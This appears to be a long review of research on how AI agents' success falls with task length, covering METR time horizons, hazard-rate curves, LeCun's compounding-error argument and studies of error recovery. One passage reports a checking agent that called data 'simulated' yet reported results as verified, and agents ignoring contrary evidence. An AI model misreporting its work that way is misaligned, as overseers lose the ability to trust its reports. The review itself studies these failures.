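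Whole tasks differ in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. A user who retries a failed task because "it works half the time" may therefore be retrying something the agent cannot do at all, and the average number of attempts in the first table does not apply to such a task.

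The third assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose each of an agent's 100 steps needs the same login, which is broken in 1% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step measured alone has a 1% error rate, so the formula gives a 63% chance of failure. The true figure is 1%, because all the errors happen in the same few runs. Errors can also make later errors more likely, as when an agent trusts a wrong number it wrote down earlier. A success rate measured on steps with no earlier errors is then a poor predictor of how the agent will do after one.

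Agents can also repair errors. A programming agent that mistypes a variable name usually gets an error message and fixes the name on its next step. If an agent makes an error in one step out of 100 and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many errors would give the same gain. So p should be the chance that a step makes no error that the agent never repairs, which nobody can measure by looking at single steps.

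The fifth assumption is that a long task is a chain of short ones. In Ord's model, a one-hour task is equivalent to six ten-minute tasks. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a 1,000-hour task, since people could split the problems among themselves. An agent that solves 90% of such problems will solve about 900 of the thousand. Its chance of solving all of them is practically zero, but few users would need that.

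METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent could be excellent at ten-minute fixes and still lose track of the overall problem. The formula may therefore overestimate the agent's chance of success, because the short tasks don't test the ability that the long one depends on.

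### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models were a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If any given token has a chance q of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. LeCun (2024) concluded in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

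If q, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph, has an even chance of being correct. If q is 0.1%, an answer of about 700 tokens has the same chance (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

LeCun knew that the argument assumed independent errors, which he called "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", but their conclusion was the same, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In July 2026 he still thought language models were a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

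Fridman asked whether models might be drawn back towards the truth, since most of what they learn from is presumably true. LeCun replied that people can ask far more questions than any training could cover, so some will always make a model produce nonsense. That is a good reason to think q will never be zero on unusual questions. But it does not answer Fridman's question, which was whether a model can recover once it has started to go wrong.

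Critics have mostly made this point about recovery. A commenter on the online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* argues that the claim already fails when models reason in writing, because they can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of ending with a correct answer then rises as the text gets longer, which is impossible under the formula.

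Another commenter defends LeCun by arguing that a model's text drifts away from anything a human would write, so the model has less and less relevant training to draw on. If that is right, q would rise with length. But the formula keeps q constant, so this is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

Even *Faith and Fate*, which LeCun cites in support, allows for recovery. Its proof for repeated steps includes a chance of getting back to a correct result, so the upper limit on success levels off above zero. The proof assumes that this chance is tiny because it considers recovery by luck, but a model that checks its work does not depend on luck to recover.

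Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that compounding errors show only that a model may fail to carry out a plan, not that it has failed to learn one. A program that checked the model's output and went back whenever it found an error might still get the right answer. They think the more serious problem is that training can fail to teach the right step at all, as with the first move in the star-shaped network, because checking and going back cannot recover a plan the model never learned.

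Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object instead to treating all tokens alike. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and argue that these key tokens carry most of the risk. If there are k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

(1 − q_key)ᵏ × (1 − q_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where q_other is close to zero. With 1,000 tokens and a 1% error rate on each, LeCun's formula gives a success rate of 0.004%. If only 90 of those tokens carry the risk, it is 40%.

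If 9% of tokens are always key, success still decays exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly. For the decay to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens, k, has to grow more slowly than the length of the text, n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, because even a book depends on a limited number of important decisions. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, so does the risk. This is plausible for some kinds of writing, but they present it as a hypothesis and have not measured k and the two error rates together on any one benchmark.

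In practice, the size of q matters more than the shape of the curve. Under LeCun's formula, a model gets half of its 10,000-token answers right if q is about 1 in 14,000. A model can do useful work despite exponential decay if the half-life is long enough. LeCun accepted, in posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make q smaller, though not zero. His defender in the online discussion complains that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length a model can manage. Sinha and colleagues count the same doubling as a reason for optimism, and it can continue for as long as developers keep halving the error rate.

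Whether the decay is exponential has to be measured. Miranda proposes fitting three models to data on success and length: one in which length makes no difference, one in which every step carries the same risk of an error and errors are permanent, and one in which the system can recover from errors. If the third fits best, LeCun's algebra would still be correct, but it would not describe the systems people use.

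## How success falls with task length in measurements

Most of the evidence on how success declines with task length comes from METR's time-horizon tests. Agents succeed less often at longer tasks in these tests, but the decline is slower than a constant risk of failure per minute would produce. Any benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, as METR's does, will show this pattern, so it doesn't establish that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

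### METR's tests and their ceiling

The current public version of the tests, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a second to about 30 hours. METR pays experts to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each agent about six times on each task, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure.

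The curve that METR fits to these scores is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time an expert would take to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A larger β moves the first figure toward 100% and the second toward 0%.

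METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with version 1.1 in early 2026. The new version more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of an early GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, progress since 2023 looked faster, with the horizon of the best models doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. Counting only models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days instead of every 109.

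These doubling times describe how h grows from one model to the next. They are compatible with any value of β, so the exponential trend in time horizons is not evidence that a given agent's success decays exponentially with task length.

METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and by 2026 METR was running out of them. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee (2026) quotes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

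Near the ceiling, failures on easy tasks can also raise the estimated horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon to about seven hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

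METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is more than twice the length at which METR's earlier measurements became unreliable.

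### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one parameter to Ord's constant hazard rate:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

The scale, s, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape, k, determines whether the hazard rate changes with length. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls. For example, when k is 0.6, the rate per minute is 60% lower at ten hours than at one hour.

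Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model he tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. Newer models had much lower hazard rates than older ones, but there was no clear trend in k.

The formula is easier to use when written with the 50% horizon, as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ). Three agents with the same four-hour horizon but different values of k would perform like this:

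| | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 (as for humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success at 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

A low k helps users who can check results and discard failures. On 16-hour tasks, the agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds three times as often as the one with a constant hazard rate. But a low k is a problem for users who need near-certainty, because the same agent reaches 99% success only on tasks of 12 seconds or less. With a k of 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, an agent succeeds on 9% of 16-hour tasks and reaches 99% success on tasks of up to a little over two minutes, which is not far from the results for a constant rate.

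The bottom row is unrealistic, since a person who could do only 0.15 seconds of work with 99% reliability would be unable to hold a job. The formula gives this result because the curve was fitted mostly to tasks of minutes and hours and must be extrapolated far beyond them to reach 99%.

The logistic curve fitted about as well as the Weibull curve. Of 14 language models, seven were fitted better by the Weibull and seven by the logistic, and the logistic fitted slightly better when all the data were analyzed together. The finding that the hazard rate falls holds with either curve, since a logistic curve with a β of 1 or less also has a hazard rate that falls throughout. The two curves differ mainly in their predictions for very short and very long tasks.

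In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that Hamilton's results had changed his mind because k, the Weibull curve's extra parameter, was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve to the logistic because he found it more plausible, but he noted that it made the 99% horizon 20 times shorter and that the data could not show which curve was right.

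Measurements are unlikely to settle this question soon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, but it has only 228 tasks across all lengths. The measurement would also require that far fewer than one task in 100 be broken or unfair. If 2% were, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Evidence from real work also suggests that success declines slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would have been about 21%. In March the figures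 were 23% and 13%, and a constant rate would have given about 5% for the longer tasks. Both pairs imply a k between 0.4 and 0.5, even lower than Hamilton's values for the best models, though the calculation is rough because it uses only two broad bands of estimated length.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A benchmark can show a falling hazard rate even if the rate never changes within any task. The low values of k therefore do not imply Hamilton's conclusion that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse; in fact they get better over time".

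Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at every length. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones, and its hazard rate is constant within each kind.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
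| 16 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% |

The agent loses 27% of its successes as task length increases from zero to one hour. It loses 7% of the remaining successes between four and five hours, and about 4% with each additional hour beyond 16. These losses shrink without any improvement in the agent, because by four hours it already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so most of its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where the risk of failure was low from the start.

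The overall success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about three hours. A researcher who assumed a constant hazard rate with a three-hour half-life would predict 2.5% success at 16 hours, a tenth of the true figure. A researcher who fitted a Weibull curve would find a k below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the agent gets better during a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates or from a suitable mixture of tasks with *rising* ones. So more data of the same kind, even enough to determine the curve exactly, would not show how hazard rates change within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates that varied widely from task to task, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, below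 Hamilton's whole range for the best models.

METR's tasks do vary this much in difficulty, even at similar lengths. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If its chance of success had been 50% on each of them, all six runs would have had the same result on only about one task in 32. Across the whole benchmark, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if success depended only on task length. Success on OpenAI's research tasks also varied, from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

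This weakens the argument that persuaded Ord. The models all attempted largely the same tasks, so a mixture that lowers k for one model is likely to lower it for the others. The fourteen low values are therefore much weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be. Ord mentioned the averaging problem in a footnote to his original paper, and Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are "basically the same thing in the available data", but their conclusions about what happens as a task goes on don't reflect these warnings.

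### Different tasks, not one run

The horizontal axis of a time-horizon curve shows the length of each task, not the time elapsed during a run. Each task has one length and each run gets one score at the end, so METR's data don't record when during a run things went wrong.

A manager deciding whether to stop an agent that has worked without trouble for three hours cannot learn from METR's curve whether the fourth hour is riskier than the first. The curve compares different tasks, such as a three-hour task about one program and a four-hour task about another. METR could answer the question only by recording when each run went irreparably wrong, or by testing shorter and longer versions of the same task.

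*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that act in a simulated environment, tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. It measured length by the number of actions in the best available reference solution, because failing agents often take more steps. Models succeeded less often at longer tasks, even when length was scaled within each family so that a family of long, hard tasks could not create the trend by itself. But the researchers point out that longer tasks may also require more searching, more objects to handle or stricter safety rules, and that their measure of length "does not show progress within one episode".

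### Using repeated runs to look inside tasks

Running the same task repeatedly can avoid part of the problem, because it shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao's test compares the chance that two runs of one task both succeed with the chance that a single run succeeds at a task twice as long.

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, two runs of a hard four-hour task both succeed with probability 6.25% × 6.25%, or 0.4%. For an easy task, the probability is 84% × 84%, or 71%. These match the success rates for single eight-hour runs, so the overall success rate is 36% in both cases. Two four-hour runs carry the same risk as one eight-hour run if the hazard rate within each task is constant. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to succeed, because the second half of the eight-hour run is riskier than the first. The long run is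 more likely to succeed if the rate falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's results using several selections of tasks and runs. In the main analyses, no model's hazard rate clearly fell within tasks, though this doesn't rule out a falling rate. For the five models with the longest horizons in METR's older set of tasks, the results suggested a rising rate.

The evidence for a rising rate is weaker than those five results suggest. Runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a broken server, which would make tasks look more consistently hard than they are. Zhao therefore compared runs launched at different times. In Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the ten leading models had enough such runs, and three of the five showed a rising rate. When Zhao instead used all pairs of runs, but only on tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten models showed a rising rate. The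 results also depend on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

A rising hazard rate also would not necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work. The test treats an eight-hour task as a four-hour task that lasts twice as long, but the eight-hour task may be harder from the start, perhaps because it needs a more complicated design. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, the test will show a rising hazard rate even if neither time spent working nor earlier mistakes ever makes an agent perform worse. Zhao concludes that distinguishing these explanations requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

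METR's data show at most that, across a collection of tasks, success falls more slowly with length than Ord's original curve predicted. That finding is relevant to someone who gives an agent a varied set of tasks, but it is nearly useless for deciding how long to leave an agent alone on a single job.

### When human time misstates difficulty

The Weibull and logistic curves both assume that success declines smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026. Using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, they estimated how human time translates into difficulty for an AI with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. They required only that longer tasks not become easier on average and that the relationship be the same for every model.

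Task difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also complicates the claim that the hazard rate falls. If success barely drops between 2 and 30 minutes, the hazard rate across the benchmark is close to zero there and must rise afterwards. No Weibull curve has a hazard rate that falls and then rises, whatever its k. The dip probably comes more from the particular tasks METR had at those lengths than from the agents.

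Nguyen and Fithian checked for overfitting by leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them. Their two statistical models beat a logistic curve on all 12 measures they used, including accuracy at the 50% and 80% horizons. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now far behind the best. The correction matters less for current AI models, but success on METR's newer, longer tasks may also fall slowly over some ranges of length and steeply over others. We therefore can't assume that an 80-hour horizon is twice as impressive as a 40-hour one.

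Random errors in the recorded task times flatten the success curve, which makes the hazard rate seem to fall faster than it does. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If a one-hour task is recorded as a four-hour task, an agent that solves it raises the apparent success rate at four hours. Long tasks recorded as short ones lower the apparent rate at shorter lengths. METR's rough correction would reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

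### Is the decay faster than linear?

How quickly success falls can depend on how task length is measured. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks that take a human 15 minutes and 70% of those that take four hours. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of human time, the agent would succeed at only about 19% (0.9^16) of the four-hour tasks. Its failure rate instead triples while the human time grows 16-fold, so success falls much more slowly with human time than constant risk predicts.

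The way the results are grouped matters too. Consider the agent with a four-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, and group its tasks into classes of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours:

| Class | Success | Drop from the class before | Average hazard rate per hour since the class before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | | |
| 1 hour | 74% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 24 points | 0.13 |
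| 16 hours | 20% | 30 points | 0.07 |

The hazard rate per hour falls by about two-thirds between the second row and the last. The decay still appears to accelerate on a chart with the four classes evenly spaced, where the line gets steeper with every class, because each class is four times as long as the one before. The same numbers can therefore support both "faster than linear" and "slower than exponential".

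Measuring length in steps could change the conclusion again. The agent that succeeds at 90% of short tasks and 70% of long ones would have a constant risk of failure per step if the long tasks needed about 3.4 times as many steps. If they needed only twice as many, the risk per step would be higher on the long tasks, and if they needed ten times as many, it would be lower. A claim about how fast success falls with length means little without a unit, because human minutes, agent steps and evenly spaced classes can each give a different answer for the same runs.

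## Errors that lead to more errors, and recovery from them

Time-horizon scores do not show what an agent does after its first mistake. It may fix the mistake on the next step, leave it uncorrected without harming the task, or build on it until the task can no longer succeed. People who say that errors "compound" often mean this third outcome. If they are right, the risk at each step depends on what has already gone wrong, whereas the formula pᴺ assumes the same risk at every step.

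### A model with a way back

Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is clean while everything the agent relies on is correct. It is contaminated once there is an error, such as a false belief or a bad file, that the agent could still fix, and failed once it can no longer recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

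For illustration, they set q to 3% and b to 5%, and varied r. After 100 steps the model gives these results:

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Share of errors the agent repairs in time | Runs that have not failed | Runs that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% | 58% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% | 73% |

Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% increases survival from about 0.1 to about 0.6, even though the agent is just as likely to make mistakes. At 25%, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step, so the agent repairs five out of six errors. The last column is the better guide to success, because a run that ends contaminated may produce a wrong answer.

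Repairing half of all errors helps about as much as making half as many, as it does under constant risk. Halving q to 1.5% with no recovery would leave 22% of runs clean, close to the 23% in the second row.

Recovery slows the exponential decay but does not eliminate it. When r is 25%, the hazard rate starts at zero, because a clean run has to become contaminated before it can fail. It settles at a little under 0.5% per step within about ten steps. Within a single run, however, the risk jumps from zero to 5% as soon as an error occurs. A flat hazard rate across many runs is therefore not evidence that errors are independent.

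Nobody has fitted these rates to data from real agents. The model also assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one, which is doubtful once the agent has copied a wrong figure into five other files.

### Why errors can grow with the square of a run's length

A result from robotics puts an upper limit on how fast errors can multiply. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers programs that learn a task, such as driving, by copying an expert. In the situations the expert meets, the program chooses the wrong action with a small probability ε. But one wrong turn can take the car onto the grass, where the expert never drove. The program has no examples to copy there, so it may get every later step wrong.

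A mistake at step 10 of a 100-step run could lead to 90 more. Ross and Bagnell proved in earlier work that an agent imitating an expert makes, on average, at most εT² more mistakes than the expert in a run of T steps. Here ε is the agent's average chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert would reach. Mistakes can grow this fast in some problems, so no general proof could replace T² with something that grows more slowly.

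The bound is much lower if mistakes are quick to undo. If one wrong action leads to at most u mistakes in total, because a competent driver could get back on the road within a few steps, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most uεT, which grows linearly with T. Here ε has to be the program's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, including on the grass.

With an ε of 0.1%, the two cases look like this:

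| Steps in the run | Wrong steps if every step after the first mistake is wrong | Wrong steps if each mistake costs at most five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | up to 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | up to 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | up to 5 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | up to 50 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps in the middle column, as quadratic growth should. If the number instead grew exponentially, by 10% with every step, 100 more steps would multiply it by almost 14,000. That could not continue for long, because a run of T steps cannot contain more than T wrong ones. Even the quadratic growth slows in the bottom row, where nearly every run has gone wrong early and the number of wrong steps grows roughly in line with the length of the run.

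These figures measure wrong steps, not failed runs. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 9.5% whether or not the first mistake leads to others, so compounding does not raise the probability of failure for a task that a single mistake would ruin. It raises that probability only for tasks that can succeed despite one mistake but not despite thirty. It also increases the damage whenever each wrong step does harm of its own.

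To make errors grow only linearly with the length of a run, Ross and colleagues let the program drive, asked the expert what to do in every situation the program reached, added the answers to the training data, and retrained the program. Repeating this process beat earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But the guarantee of linear growth depends on u, the number of further errors one mistake can cause even if the expert takes over. If the car goes over a cliff, no expert can bring it back, so u is as large as the number of steps left in the run and the bound is quadratic again.

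Language models also begin by copying, since they first learn to predict text that others wrote. Developers then train many of them by trial and error, which exposes them to situations their own mistakes created. By analogy, this second kind of training should make errors less likely to lead to more errors.

### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested this directly by giving models the same adding task that GPT-5 had done in one go, but one number at a time. They replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many of these were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't count against it.

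The more errors the researchers planted in the record, the more new ones the models made. The models may have been continuing the pattern, since they first learn to predict what usually comes next, and a record full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the difficulty of the tasks cannot explain the result, which makes it the best evidence that errors can cause more errors.

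The experiment also separated the effect of errors in the history from the effect of its length. With an error-free history, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But those large models also became less accurate when their history contained errors.

Reasoning stopped earlier errors from leading to more errors, at least in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. When these models wrote out their working before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error training may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when working out new ones.

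Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the earlier turns contain nothing important. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context window, the amount of text they can read at once, so their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 models gained little from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

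Agents do more complex tasks than arithmetic, such as booking flights or fixing software. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the same effect of earlier errors leading to later ones, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. Because the task stayed the same, the drop shows that a long history hurts performance, but it doesn't show that past errors do.

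### Repeated runs of the same task

Another way to rule out task difficulty is to compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 515 cases, the same model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others. Lee counted a tool as part of the usual path for a task if more than half of the successful runs at that task used it.

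After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate compares calls within the same run, so a weak model or a hard task can't explain the increase. Wang and colleagues count it among the results that support a causal claim.

That is too generous, because calls to a tool tend to come in bunches for ordinary reasons. An agent that uses an unusual program to open five files will make five off-path calls in a row, and none of them need be a mistake. The rise was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). If it mainly measured errors leading to more errors, the gap should be wider. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the path and the outcome, and proposes an experiment that would branch a run partway through and steer one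 copy back onto the path.

Successful and failed runs used much the same tools for the first half and began to differ only later. From this, Lee estimates that if, three-quarters of the way through, the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual path were stopped and restarted, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would keep to the usual path as well as successful runs do.

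### What happens after a first mistake

Rahman and colleagues collected annotated runs of agents left to make their own mistakes. Agents that made an identifiable first mistake went on to fail the task 69.5% of the time. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Differences between tasks could produce much of that jump. Suppose that errors never cause other errors, that 5% of all steps belong to very hard tasks, and that agents get half the steps wrong on those tasks and 1% wrong on the others. An agent that has just made an error is then probably on a hard task, so its next step will be wrong 37% of the time, compared with 2.3% after a correct step. This is a 16-fold jump, while Rahman and colleagues found jumps of 11-fold and 14-fold.

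Real tasks may not differ this much, and the planted errors show that some of the effect is real, but nobody can tell how much from the pooled figures. The 69.5% figure has the same weakness, because an agent attempting a task beyond its ability will make a mistake and then fail, but it might have failed without the mistake. Wang and colleagues mention a similar problem in research on predicting failure. Predictors that looked accurate were mostly distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, and early in a run they could barely distinguish attempts that would fail from attempts at the same task that would succeed.

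The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, but computer-use agents did so in only 19%. About three-quarters of all the runs in the collection were computer use, so the average mostly reflects those runs.

Software agents did better than computer-use agents, although they were no more alert to their mistakes. Their reasoning did not identify the mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each environment gives. This explanation fits the three-state model, in which outside checks raise r, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

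The step-by-step figures don't measure r, the model's recovery rate. Recovery in the model means getting rid of the false belief, but annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at that point, so a sensible step based on a false belief could count as correct. In software engineering, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time, but this doesn't mean the agent recovered that often. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

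### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues looked for such beliefs in the records of 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents mostly answered questions or wrote programs. They had Claude read each record in full and note where the earliest fatal error occurred, what contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted it before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. About 63% of the failed runs contained contrary evidence that the agents did not use.

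A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, and the agents tried a remedy in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but no remedy fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the agents soon repeated the same loop in a different form. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it from the saved copy.

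This does not show that agents never repair their errors, because the sample consists entirely of failures, and a run in which the agents had repaired the fatal error would probably not be in it. Even in these failed runs, agents in several cases fixed a step that human labelers had marked as the decisive mistake, then failed because of something else. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers would have to apply the same method to successful runs.

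The results also call for caution because no human has checked the annotations for consistency, though in 59% of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the error within one step of where people had marked it. Some failures also had causes outside the agents. In 25 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent, and the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had given.

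Early errors are compatible with Lee's finding that failed runs look normal until late, because an agent can hold a false belief for a long time while using the same tools as other agents. Many of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single decisive mistake and were closer to gradual drift.

### Do longer runs fail more randomly?

Whether a retry will help depends on whether the agent would make the same mistake again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

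For example, two agents might each write a program ten times, with ten tests checking every program. One agent always fails the same three tests, so its error rate is 30%, all of it bias, and its incoherence is zero. The other agent passes each test in seven of its ten attempts, and the tests it fails vary between attempts. Its error rate is also 30%, but by the formula, bias accounts for 9 points (0.3²) and variance for the other 21 (0.7 × 0.3), so its incoherence is 70%.

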